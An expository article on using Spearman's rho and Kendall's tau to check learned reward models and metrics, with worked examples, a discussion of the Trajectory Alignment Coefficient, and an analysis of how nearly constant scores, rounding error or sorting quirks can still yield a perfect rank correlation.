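# Spearman rank correlation as a test of learned rewards and metrics, and its failure on nearly constant scores

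## Spearman's coefficient, tied ranks and reference rankings

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written ρ or rho, measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 the orderings are identical, at −1 one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 knowing one is little help in guessing the other. Machine-learning researchers use rho to check functions that score quality. These include reward models, which score another system's outputs so that training can push that system towards higher scores, and automatic metrics, which score translations or summaries in place of human judges. If a function puts items in much the same order as people do, rho is high, and developers take this as evidence that the function measures the right thing. But rho depends only on order, so a function whose outputs hardly differ can still reach +1.

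Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the system drafts five answers, A to E. These answers form a *group* because they respond to one prompt and are compared only with each other. The *score function* is the learned reward or metric under test. Here it is a reward model that takes the question and one answer and returns a number, with higher meaning better. Several people then read the five answers and agree on an order from worst to best. Their order is the *reference ranking*, the one the tester trusts. A known reward or measured outcomes could supply this ranking instead.

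*P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on reward models fitted to individual users, had six language models answer each query and three models grade the answers against a rubric, then computed Spearman's coefficient between each reward model's ranking and the ranking from the grades. That reference ranking deserves less trust than one from a panel of people, because the graders were models and two of the three had also written some of the answers. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), on reward models for robots, has human ratings for 1,000 randomly chosen test instances. Its 4-billion-parameter model reached a rho of 0.42 when it scored items singly and 0.55 when it judged them in pairs. The paper treats 0.50 as the conventional threshold for a strong correlation, but there is no agreed threshold, and other published scales use 0.7 or 0.85.

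### Computing rho for five answers

Suppose people rank five answers A, B, C, D, E, from worst to best, and the reward model's scores give the same order except that C is above D.

| Answer | Score | Rank by score | Rank by people | Difference d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1.1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 2.6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

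Rho is the Pearson correlation of the two columns of ranks, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, defines it. Pearson's coefficient, the ordinary correlation, measures how closely a set of points follows a rising or falling straight line. It is the sum of the products of paired deviations, each taken from the mean of its own list, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations.

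Both rank columns have a mean of 3. The deviations are −2, −1, 1, 0, 2 by score and −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 by people. The products are 4, 1, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 9. Each column's squared deviations add up to 10. So

ρ = 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9.

There is a shortcut, which Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, print as the definition:

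ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items. Here Σd² = 2 and n = 5, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 again.

The shortcut assumes that there are no ties. Without ties, each column contains the whole numbers from 1 to n exactly once, so its squared deviations add up to S = n(n² − 1)/12, which is 10 for five items. Expanding the squares gives Σd² = 2S − 2 × (the sum of products), and dividing by 2S turns the Pearson formula into the shortcut. If two items share a rank, that column's total is no longer S, so this derivation doesn't apply.

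Because the rank differences are squared, misplacing an answer by several ranks lowers rho far more than misplacing it by one. If the best and worst of five answers are swapped and the middle three stay in place, Σd² is 32 and rho falls to −0.6. A group this small can also produce a high rho by chance. Five items have 120 possible orders, of which one gives a rho of 1.0 and four give 0.9, so a function that orders answers at random will score 0.9 or better about 4% of the time.

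The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced rank correlation in 1904. His formulation differed slightly from the one used today, according to StatsRef's *rank correlation*.

### Ties, average ranks and Kendall's tau

If the reward model instead gives C and D the same score, 1.5, they share positions 3 and 4. The usual rule gives each the mean of those positions, 3.5, called the *average rank*. The ranks still sum to 15, as they did before the tie. *Spearman Rank-Order Correlation*, a manual page for the statistics package SAS, and the Python scientific library SciPy both describe average ranks as standard practice, though other tie rules exist.

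With ranks 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5 and 5, the products of deviations add up to 9.5. So do the squared deviations of the score ranks, while the people's column keeps its 10. Rho is therefore 9.5 / √(9.5 × 10), or about 0.975. (The shortcut is off by very little here, but its error can grow large when many items tie.)

The tied score is a little higher than one might expect. If the reward model had broken the tie at random, it would have scored 1.0 half the time and 0.9 the other half, for an average of 0.95. The tie scores 0.025 more because it shrinks the spread of the ranks, and Pearson's formula divides by that spread.

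Kendall's tau compares the same two orderings by counting pairs. *A new measure of rank correlation* (Kendall, 1938) proposed the coefficient and gave the distribution of its values over all possible rankings. *The treatment of ties in ranking problems* (Kendall, 1945) extended the method to tied ranks.

Five answers make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same member on top, and discordant if they disagree. In the original table every pair is concordant except C with D, which gives nine concordant pairs and one discordant. Write P for the number of concordant pairs and Q for the number of discordant ones. Then

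tau-a = (P − Q) / (number of all pairs) = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

The second version, tau-b, changes only the denominator:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)).

T is the number of pairs tied only in the first list, and U is the number tied only in the second. A pair tied in both lists is not included in T or U. With no ties, both brackets equal ten and tau-b is also 0.8.

If the reward model ties C and D while the people still separate them, P is 9, Q is 0 and T is 1. Tau-a is then 0.9, and tau-b is 9/√(10 × 9), about 0.95. If the people also tie C and D, tau-b and rho both rise to 1.0, but tau-a stays at 0.9 even though the two orderings now match exactly.

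| Case | rho | tau-a | tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model swaps C and D | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reward model ties C and D | 0.975 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Reward model and people both tie C and D | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Reward model swaps A and E | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

According to Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, tau-a suits the case where one ranking is true and free of ties and the other comes from an observer who sometimes fails to tell items apart. The observer should have separated every pair, so every pair stays in the denominator. Tau-a equals the average of tau over all the ways of breaking the ties, which for the tied C and D is the average of 0.8 and 1.0. Tau-b suits the case where both rankings come from observers and there is no true ranking to compare them to. A tied pair then gives no evidence about agreement.

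Checking a score function against a trusted reference seems much closer to the first case, at least when the reference has no ties. Tau-b is nonetheless the common choice. It is the default in SciPy, which does not implement tau-a separately, and Gao and colleagues use it throughout.

### What ranking keeps and what it throws away

A function f is strictly increasing if f(x) is less than f(y) whenever x is less than y. Applying such a function to all the scores preserves their order and any ties, so the ranks do not change, and neither do rho and both taus. For example, cubing the five scores in the first table, exponentiating them, or dividing them all by a million and adding seven leaves rho at 0.9.

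Pearson's coefficient is computed on the raw values, so it can be below 1 even when two sets of scores have the same order. Suppose people rate the five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a score function returns 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The orders match, so rho is 1.0, but Pearson's coefficient is only 0.76 because the points lie on a steep curve rather than a straight line.

Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, draw the same contrast with two invented translation metrics. One is noisy but roughly linear in the human scores, and the other ranks translations exactly as the human scores do but follows a curve. Pearson's correlation is higher for the first, and Kendall's tau is higher for the second. *Ties Matter* calls Spearman a compromise because it agrees with Pearson on the noisy metric and with Kendall on the curved one. Pearson is also sensitive to outliers. Adding one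 at (100, 100) to the noisy metric raises its Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's tau is 0.82.

Neither Pearson's coefficient nor rho measures how widely the scores vary. Both stay the same if every score is divided by a million, or if the scores are rescaled by any other positive factor or shifted by a constant. Pearson's coefficient does depend on the *relative* sizes of the gaps within a list, which rho ignores.

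The relative sizes of the gaps between scores can matter in practice. If a metric misorders two translation systems that are almost equally good, the error is trivial, but a rank correlation penalizes it as much as swapping any other pair of neighbours. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) gives this as the reason the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares metrics every year, moved to Pearson in 2014 for comparing whole systems. Some work on reward models also uses Pearson. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how alike language models' open-ended answers are, used it to correlate reward-model scores with average human ratings. This analysis concerned answers of similar quality, which a good score function should rate about equally, whereas a strict ranking can show near-equality only as a tie.

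### One correlation or an average over groups

A real test has many prompts, each with its own group of answers, and there are two common ways to get one number from them. The tester can pool the answers to all the prompts and compute a single correlation, which Gao and colleagues call the global level, or compute a correlation within each group and average the results, which they call the input level.

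The grouped average and the pooled coefficient can have opposite signs. For example, people might rate three answers to one prompt 1, 2 and 3, and three answers to another prompt 8, 9 and 10, while a score function gives the same answers 3, 2, 1 and 10, 9, 8. The order within each prompt is exactly reversed, so the grouped average is −1, and choosing the highest-scoring answer to either prompt would select the worst one. Pooling all six answers gives a rho of +0.54, because the function correctly scores the second prompt's answers above the first's.

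The grouped average can also be higher than the pooled rho. If a function orders each group perfectly but scores every answer in the weaker group above every answer in the stronger one, the grouped average is +1 and the pooled rho is −0.54. That function would work for choosing among answers to one prompt but not for judging which prompts a system handles badly. The pooled rho also requires reference values that are comparable across prompts. If people only ordered the answers within each prompt, as with the carpet question, only the grouped average can be computed.

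Deutsch and colleagues report that, for scores on individual translations, the WMT organisers historically computed a correlation within each group of translations of the same source segment and averaged the results. In 2021 the organisers pooled all the translations instead, and in 2022 they used both methods and a third that groups by translation system.

Gao and colleagues measured how much such choices matter, using 32 automatic metrics and six datasets of human judgements. They combined four ways of grouping with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall's tau-b to get twelve measures. On a summarisation dataset, no two measures ranked the metrics identically, and changing the grouping changed the ranking more than changing the coefficient did. They then split the inputs in half at random, 1,000 times, and checked how consistently each measure ranked the metrics across the two halves. With Spearman's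 coefficient, the average agreement was 0.770 for pooling and 0.738 for averaging over inputs. It was only 0.485 when they correlated each system's average scores, which leaves one data point per system (between 5 and 16 in their data).

On these figures, pooling is slightly more stable than averaging by group. That stability has limited value, since a pooled correlation can be stable because it keeps picking up the same differences between prompts. The grouped average is better suited to a reward model that chooses among answers to one prompt. But it relies on very short lists, and with three answers to a prompt, a random order has a one in six chance of a perfect correlation.

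## The case for certifying a metric by its ranking

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau discard the sizes of score differences. Many researchers who build reward models consider this an advantage, because those sizes often mean little.

Reward models for chatbots commonly learn from comparisons. People pick the better of two answers, and training adjusts the model until its scores predict their picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j is

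P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)),

where r_i and r_j are the two scores. Only the difference appears in the formula. If C scores 1.9 and D scores 1.1, C has a 69% chance of winning, and it has the same chance if they score 101.9 and 101.1. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further. They argue that a reward model has to be right only up to an increasing transformation, because its job is to identify the good response. They call this property order consistency, and they show that ordinary classifiers can be trained for it as well as Bradley-Terry models.

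Such scores do have a unit of sorts, since under Bradley-Terry a gap of 0.8 means the higher-scoring answer has a 69% chance of winning. But the size of a gap depends on how much the raters disagree as well as on the answers. More consistent raters would have produced wider gaps for the same answers.

Choosing the best candidate doesn't need sizes either. Someone who wants the best of five answers takes the one with the highest score, and any increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same pick. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, treat the choice of a base model in this way. They look for a score, computed before the expensive later stages of training, that orders base models as their finished versions will perform. Their score is the share of answer pairs in which the base model gives the better answer a higher probability.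 It favoured a 4-billion-parameter model over a 7-billion-parameter one, and the smaller model did come out ahead after further training. (They checked the score across many models with Pearson's coefficient, however, so that evidence concerns a linear relationship and not only an order.)

Defenders also claim that people rank items more reliably than they score them. The evidence for this is thinner. In *TrustRoboReward*, every reward model agreed better with human ratings when it compared items in pairs than when it scored them singly, but that finding is about models, not human raters. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, argue for ratings because a comparison gives one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the preferred item is or whether both are bad. They cite White and colleagues (2024), who found that people giving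 ratings felt less mental strain and succeeded more often than people stating preferences.

Kharyal and colleagues use the ratings only as an order. Their method takes one item from each rating class and penalises the reward model when its ranking of those items differs from the order of the classes. They also let the classes split and merge during training, because people adjust their standards over time. This supports a narrower claim than the usual one, which is that judging one item better than another requires no fixed standard, even though what counts as "good" may change during a session.

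### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The most practical argument for ranking is that it saves computation. This matters especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The direct way to test a reward function is to train a *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions, and watch what it does. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) object that this takes a lot of computation and tempts designers to tune the reward to one learning algorithm or one environment. They propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which requires no training.

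A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. The reward function gives each step a number, and the trajectory's return is the discounted sum

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A person looks at pairs of trajectories and decides which is better, or that they are equally good. The reward function orders the same pairs by return. TAC is tau-b between these two sets of judgements. The person doesn't have to compare every pair, because TAC uses only the pairs they did compare. Nor does anyone have to know the true reward, which earlier measures of distance between reward functions require.

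TAC can also compare rankings that include gambles between trajectories. In an example from the paper, a reward function gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings then disagree on one of the six pairs, and TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Without the gamble, the rankings match and TAC is 1.0.

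The gamble partly answers the complaint that rankings ignore size. The gamble ranks below staying parked only if the crash penalty is more than 90, so ranking it tests the size of the penalty. In the studies below, people ranked single trajectories, which doesn't test this.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that TAC stays the same under two changes that leave a reward function equivalent for learning. One is to multiply every reward by a positive constant and add another constant. The other is potential-based shaping, which designers use to speed up learning. Designers assign each state s a number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The first step of a trajectory adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel in the same way until only −Φ(s₀) remains. If all trajectories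 start in the same state, every return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

The shared start is necessary as well as sufficient, because if two sets of trajectories have different distributions of starting states, some choice of Φ reverses their order. Both invariance results assume tasks that run forever. In tasks that end, adding a positive constant to each step's reward raises the total more for longer runs, which can change the ranking.

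### Whether the coefficient helps practitioners

To test whether TAC is useful, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners. They used a small grid world in which an agent must find food and water, and measured success by the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. In each round, a participant saw two reward functions and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Every participant worked under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with TAC added, and with TAC and a plot comparing the rankings.

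| Condition | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 0.65 | 3.19 |
| With TAC | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| With TAC and plot | 0.95 | 1.83 |

Both improvements were statistically significant. Participants also took about half as long with TAC (334 seconds against 661), but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the times exclude the work of producing the expert's ranking. The "expert" was the task's own success measure, so the reference ranking could not be wrong. Participants could just pick the function with the higher TAC, so the study seems to be less a test of human judgement than of TAC itself, which was usually higher for the reward function that trained better policies.

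The study also gives an idea of how much work TAC can save. To learn which reward functions really were better, the researchers trained three learning algorithms, each with 18 settings and 10 random seeds, for a total of 540 training runs per reward function. Ranking 12 trajectories takes at most 66 comparisons, and TAC computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with TAC from 1,200, at least in this grid world.

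Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tried a harder task. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land between two flags. Five saw the returns their weights gave to each pair of example trajectories, and six saw the same returns plus TAC. Agents trained on the final reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time when the practitioner had seen TAC and 20% when they had not (p = 0.042). Practitioners who saw TAC also reported 30% less workload.

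These groups are very small. Without TAC, the mean success rate was 0.20 and the standard error was also 0.20, which is about as large as it can be for five success rates with that mean. This means that one participant's reward function worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. If one more participant's reward function had worked every time, the group's average would have doubled.

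Other researchers already use the coefficient to screen reward functions before training or to evaluate learned ones. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes many candidate reward functions for a racing game, and the system computes an alignment coefficient for each and trains agents only on the top few. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, evaluate learned reward functions by their TAC on 500 trajectories. These form 124,750 pairs, far too many for a person to compare, but a known reward function can order every pair.

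### Training on the coefficient

Even with TAC, the Lunar Lander participants revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the test into a training objective. A count of concordant pairs is unsuitable for this because it doesn't change when a score moves slightly, which gives gradient-based training no direction to follow. Their Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve:

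Soft-TAC = average over pairs of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)).

Here y is +1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second, and α sets how steep the curve is. Since tanh runs from −1 to +1, a very large α gives every concordant pair almost +1 and every discordant pair almost −1, and the average approaches TAC. With a moderate α, a pair in the right order by a tiny margin scores close to 0, so the training objective, unlike TAC, depends partly on the size of the margin.

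They prove two results for the limit of infinite α. If the labels contain no errors and some available reward function satisfies all of them, the reward functions that minimise the loss are exactly those that order every labelled pair as the person did. If each label has less than a 50% chance of being wrong, the best reward function is the same as with clean labels.

The practical comparison was with cross-entropy, the standard loss for learning from preferences. Reacher is a simulated robot arm, and Hopper is a one-legged robot. Higher numbers are better, except for lap time.

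| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's default reward | p, Soft-TAC against cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, success rate | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Reacher, final return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 | 0.055 |
| Hopper, final return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 | 0.40 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 | 0.003 |

Only the racing result is statistically significant. In that experiment, training adjusted only the reward function's weight for progress along the track. Soft-TAC settled on a weight of 7.0 and cross-entropy on 0.5. According to the researchers, pairs that cross-entropy could not order correctly kept affecting training until they cancelled out the others, whereas Soft-TAC largely ignores badly misordered pairs because its curve is flat for them. This protects against wrong labels, but training could also ignore correct labels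 on pairs that the model has badly misordered.

### Pairwise accuracy and the true reward gap

Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, apply the case for order to robot arms. Their model takes two camera images and a written goal and returns one score. They trained it on 24 simulated tasks with known rewards, telling it only which of two states had the higher reward. Their reason is that rescaling a reward by a positive factor or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so order matters more than absolute scale. (The premise doesn't quite reach the conclusion. Those changes preserve the relative sizes of the gaps, which an arbitrary increasing function does not.)

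Their first measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the state with the higher true reward gets the higher score. They scaled each task's rewards to a range of 1 and left out pairs whose rewards differed by less than 0.01. They also used the best camera set-up and wording for each task, which makes the result look somewhat better. Accuracy was above 80% for true reward gaps between 0.06 and 0.7, and lower for smaller and larger gaps.

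Accuracy is low on near-ties, as expected, but it also drops for reward gaps above 0.7 because the expert policies that supplied some of the data switched to random actions once they had solved a task. An object might then slip from the gripper, so two nearly identical images could have very different rewards. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set therefore depends heavily on which gaps the set contains.

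Krack and colleagues also computed Kendall's tau within single trajectories, ten from expert policies and ten from random ones for each task. Tau was much higher for the experts. In random trajectories the rewards stay low, so the order rests on small differences, but a robot learning from scratch begins with just this kind of behaviour. (They describe tau as using consecutive pairs only, though the formula they print sums over all pairs.)

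The model did much worse on closing a drawer when it was trained only on opening one. Pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about chance, and tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Part of the drop comes from the reference, because the true reward for closing the drawer is almost always zero in random trajectories, while the model's predictions keep varying. On expert trajectories alone, tau fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

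### Size can be recalibrated and order cannot

Rank correlation ignores how far apart the scores are, but defenders can reply that spacing is easier to fix than order. In the earlier example, where scores of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are compared with ratings of 1 to 5, taking the base-10 logarithm and adding 1 recovers the ratings exactly. But if the metric puts C above D when people put D above C, no increasing function of the scores can correct the order. On this view, a tester should certify the order first and fit the spacing afterwards.

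*Rewarding DINO* offers some support for certifying a metric by its ranking. Krack and colleagues trained a reward model on order alone, then fitted a function that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the higher-scored state is better. The probabilities were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points when the function had one adjustable parameter, and by 0.1 when it was fitted by isotonic regression, which allows any function that never decreases. The function calibrates confidence in the order of two states, but not the size of a reward.

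Recalibration also needs reference values with meaningful magnitudes, so it can't be done if people only ranked the answers. It helps little when the scores barely differ, because a function that stretches the tiny gaps between them stretches the noise too. A good fit also doesn't show whether the right order is enough to train on.

### What the certificate takes for granted

The value of a high rank correlation depends on the accuracy of the reference ranking. Muslimani and colleagues warn that TAC can mislead a designer if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes. Much of the favourable evidence comes from settings that avoid this problem, because the grid world's success measure supplied the ranking and lap times supplied the labels for fast driving. The reference ranking may be wrong when a panel judges open-ended answers. It may also be wrong in value-order correlation,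 which compares a robot reward model's predicted progress with the time order of video frames.

The ranked items also have to resemble those the score function will meet in use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their 500 trajectories from successive stages of training a policy on the true reward. These show what an agent does on the way to good behaviour, but an agent trained on a flawed reward may behave in ways they don't include. The kind of item matters too. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning several objectives from preferences, measures Spearman's rho over individual states and Kendall's tau over whole trajectories, because a reward model can order states well and still misorder trajectories. It also reports that on Hopper, a rival method had the higher tau and TAC despite a much weaker correlation over states.

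Finally, the differences between the scores have to be real. Krack and colleagues left out pairs whose *true* rewards were nearly equal, but that rule sets no minimum gap between predicted scores. TAC has no minimum either, since it treats two returns as tied only when they are exactly equal. Returns of 10 and 10.000001 count as a clear preference, just as 0 and 10 do, so a reward function whose returns differ only in the sixth decimal place can have a TAC of 1.0.

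## How a nearly constant score gets a perfect correlation

Suppose people rank five answers from 1, the worst, to 5, the best, and a reward model scores them, in the same order, as

0.700000000001, 0.700000000002, 0.700000000003, 0.700000000004 and 0.700000000005.

The model's five scores are 0.7 + k × 10⁻¹² for k = 1 to 5. For nearly every purpose, it has given all five answers the same score. But the scores rise in the reference order, so their ranks are 1 to 5 and rho is 1.0, the same as for an excellent reward model.

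The result depends on how the computer stores the scores. Double precision, the usual format in statistical software, has steps of about 10⁻¹⁶ near 0.7, so the five scores stay distinct. Single precision, which is common in neural networks, has steps of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ near 0.7, so all five become the same number. In bfloat16, which many language models use, the steps are about 0.004. When all the scores are equal, rho is undefined, and SciPy returns "not a number" with a warning that the input is constant. Its documentation lists no warning for nearly constant scores.

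A list like this is *nearly constant*, meaning its spread is smaller than the differences the score function can measure or its users care about.

### Why shrinking the spread changes nothing

Any list of scores can take the form a + εx, where a is a constant, x is a pattern of differences and ε sets their size. In the example a is 0.7, x is (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and ε is 10⁻¹². As long as ε is above zero, a + εx is a strictly increasing function of x, so the ranks are those of x, and

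ρ(a + εx, y) = ρ(x, y) for every ε > 0,

where y is the reference. The standard deviation of the scores is ε times that of x, so it shrinks towards zero along with ε, while rho stays where it was.

At ε = 0 the equation no longer holds. All the items tie, so each gets the average rank (n + 1)/2, every deviation from the mean rank is zero, and Pearson's formula gives 0/0. The limit as ε shrinks to 0 doesn't determine a value either, because it equals ρ(x, y), which depends on the pattern x. The limit is +1 for x = (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and −1 for the reverse pattern, although both lists of scores approach the same constant. Two score functions that agree to eleven decimal places can therefore have Spearman correlations of +1 and −1.

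Pearson's coefficient on the raw scores is no help here, since it is also 1.0 for the five scores around 0.7.

In practice the break comes a little before ε reaches zero, when the scores differ by too little for the number format to distinguish them. Scores close to zero can differ by much less and still remain distinct, because floating-point numbers are closer together there. For example, the scores 1 × 10⁻²⁰ to 5 × 10⁻²⁰ remain distinct even in single precision.

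### A small residue that follows the reference

A reward model might give every answer a score of 0.7 plus a billionth per word. Its rho is then the rank correlation between answer length and people's ranking, however small the length term. If people prefer the longer answers in a group, rho can be 1.0. Averaging over many groups doesn't remove the effect, because it recurs wherever people prefer longer answers.

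Rounding errors can also depend on length. Suppose a reward function gives a robot 0.1 at every step and scores a run by its mean reward. Every run should score 0.1. But if the program adds the rewards one at a time in double precision and then divides, a run of three steps scores 0.10000000000000002 and a run of ten steps scores 0.09999999999999999. If the reference favours runs that finish sooner, the function has ordered this pair correctly. (The error doesn't change steadily with length, so agreement on a longer list would usually be partial.)

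*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) constructs a predictor that gets a perfect result in this way without using the items' features. Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one item, trains a model on the others, predicts the removed item's label, and repeats this for every item. The predictor returns minus the average of the training labels. With labels of 0 and 1, removing an item labelled 1 lowers that average slightly and removing an item labelled 0 raises it slightly, so the prediction is always higher for items labelled 1.

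If 100 of 251 items have the label 1, the predictor returns −99/250 = −0.396 when the missing label is 1 and −100/250 = −0.400 when it is 0. The difference is always 1/(N − 1) for N items, here 0.004, so it shrinks as the dataset grows. On randomly generated data, Austin and colleagues measured an area under the ROC curve of 1.0. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen 0. Rho would also be 1.0, since the predictions and the labels divide the items into the same two tied sets.

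That predictor was built adversarially, but ordinary models' scores also shift slightly depending on the held-out label. A logistic regression with nothing to learn from tends to predict roughly the average training label, so its scores shift in the opposite direction. On random data, Austin and colleagues found an average area under the curve of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. When they also removed one training item with the opposite label each time to keep the average constant, the result returned to about 0.5.

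Dividing a good reward model's scores by a trillion and adding 0.7 makes the differences between them as small as those from a length term, but the differences still carry information about quality. A high rho doesn't distinguish the two cases. A tester could do so by computing rho on groups in which people prefer the shorter answers, where the length term would get a negative rho and the rescaled reward model would not.

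### Independent noise in small groups

Suppose the differences around 0.7 are random errors unrelated to quality. If no items tie, all n! orders of n items are equally likely and only one matches the reference, so the chance of a perfect rho is 1/n!.

| Answers in the group | Chance of a perfect order | Expected perfect groups in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | 167 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | 42 |
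| 5 | 1 in 120 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 in 40,320 | 0.02 |

Noise distorts an average over many groups less than a length term does. Noise makes every order as likely as its reverse, which has the opposite rho, so the expected rho is zero. The variance of rho for a random order of n answers is 1/(n − 1), and the average over G groups has a standard deviation of 1/√(G(n − 1)), or about 0.06 for 100 groups of four answers. About four of those groups will probably have a rho of 1.0, but an average above 0.12 would be unusual.

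The danger is greater when a developer has only one group, or chooses the best of many score functions. If 50 versions of a reward model produce only independent noise, the chance that at least one orders a given group of four perfectly is 1 − (23/24)⁵⁰, or about 88%. Running the chosen version again may not expose the problem, because rounding errors often repeat exactly when the same program runs on the same machine.

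A significance test gives some protection. SciPy's documentation suggests a permutation test for samples below about 500 observations, because the p-value SciPy normally reports for rho is accurate only for very large samples. The permutation test computes rho for every possible pairing of the two lists and counts how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. In SciPy's example with six items, the usual p-value is 0.072 and the exact one is 0.103. With four items, even two lists in exactly the same order have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

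But the five scores around 0.7 would pass a permutation test, with a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. The test uses only the ranks, so it ignores the spread of the scores, as rho does. It tests whether the order is a coincidence, and an order that comes from a length term is not a coincidence.

### Arithmetic that splits ties

Two identical stored numbers normally stay identical when a program does the same thing to both. A tie can split, however, if the program reaches two equal values by different calculations. Koncevičius (2019), in *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test*, raised this problem on a mailing list for developers of R, a programming language for statistics. In reply, Ben Bolker printed the results of three subtractions that all equal 0.1 on paper:

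| Subtraction | Result in double precision | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.10000000000000003331 | 3 |
| 0.3 − 0.2 | 0.09999999999999997780 | 1 |
| 0.2 − 0.1 | 0.10000000000000000555 | 2 |

Suppose a score function subtracts a baseline from each answer's raw score, and the exact difference is the same for three answers. The function should tie them, but rounding error makes the computer rank them 3, 1 and 2. If people happen to rank them 3, 1 and 2 as well, rho is 1.0, and if people rank them in the reverse order, rho is −1.0.

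Koncevičius gave an example with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between paired values centre on a chosen number. The eight pairs run from 0.9 and 0.8 down to 0.2 and 0.1, so every exact difference is 0.1, and Koncevičius tested whether the differences centre on that value. In double precision, seven of them came out slightly below 0.1 and one matched it exactly. The test returned a p-value of 0.015, which most researchers would take as evidence against 0.1, the correct value. R's t-test, which uses the sizes of the differences, stopped with an error because the data were "essentially constant". Rank correlation has the same weakness as the Wilcoxon test, because ranking makes an error in the seventeenth decimal place count as much as a real difference.

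Makers of statistical software have treated this as a fault. According to SAS's *Problem Note 62610*, its correlation procedure used to compare values directly, so it could treat nearly equal values as different when computing Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients. Newer versions allow a small tolerance. The R Project (2026) has changed the Wilcoxon test in its development version to round values to seven digits by default before ranking them.

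The example in the SAS note also shows that merging close values can erase real differences. It uses 10 − 10⁻ˣ for x from 1 to 18, which gives 9.9, 9.99, 9.999 and so on. These values rise with x, so rho is 1.0 in exact arithmetic. In double precision the last three all round to 10, and a tolerance merges more of them. The program cannot distinguish a tiny gap caused by rounding error from a real difference.

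### A sort that keeps tied items in input order

Some programs can also produce a perfect correlation from exactly equal scores, because they rank items by their position in a sorted list. A *stable* sort keeps tied items in their input order. If every score is 0.7 and the input file lists the five answers from worst to best, the program assigns them ranks 1 to 5 and rho is 1.0, or −1.0 if the file lists them from best to worst.

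Average ranks avoid this, so the risk is mainly in code that ranks by sorting instead. The argsort function in NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, returns the order that would sort a list. Its default method can leave tied values in input order, and a stable sort, which the programmer has to request, always does. Video frames arrive in time order, so value-order correlation can have the same error if its code ranks predictions with argsort.

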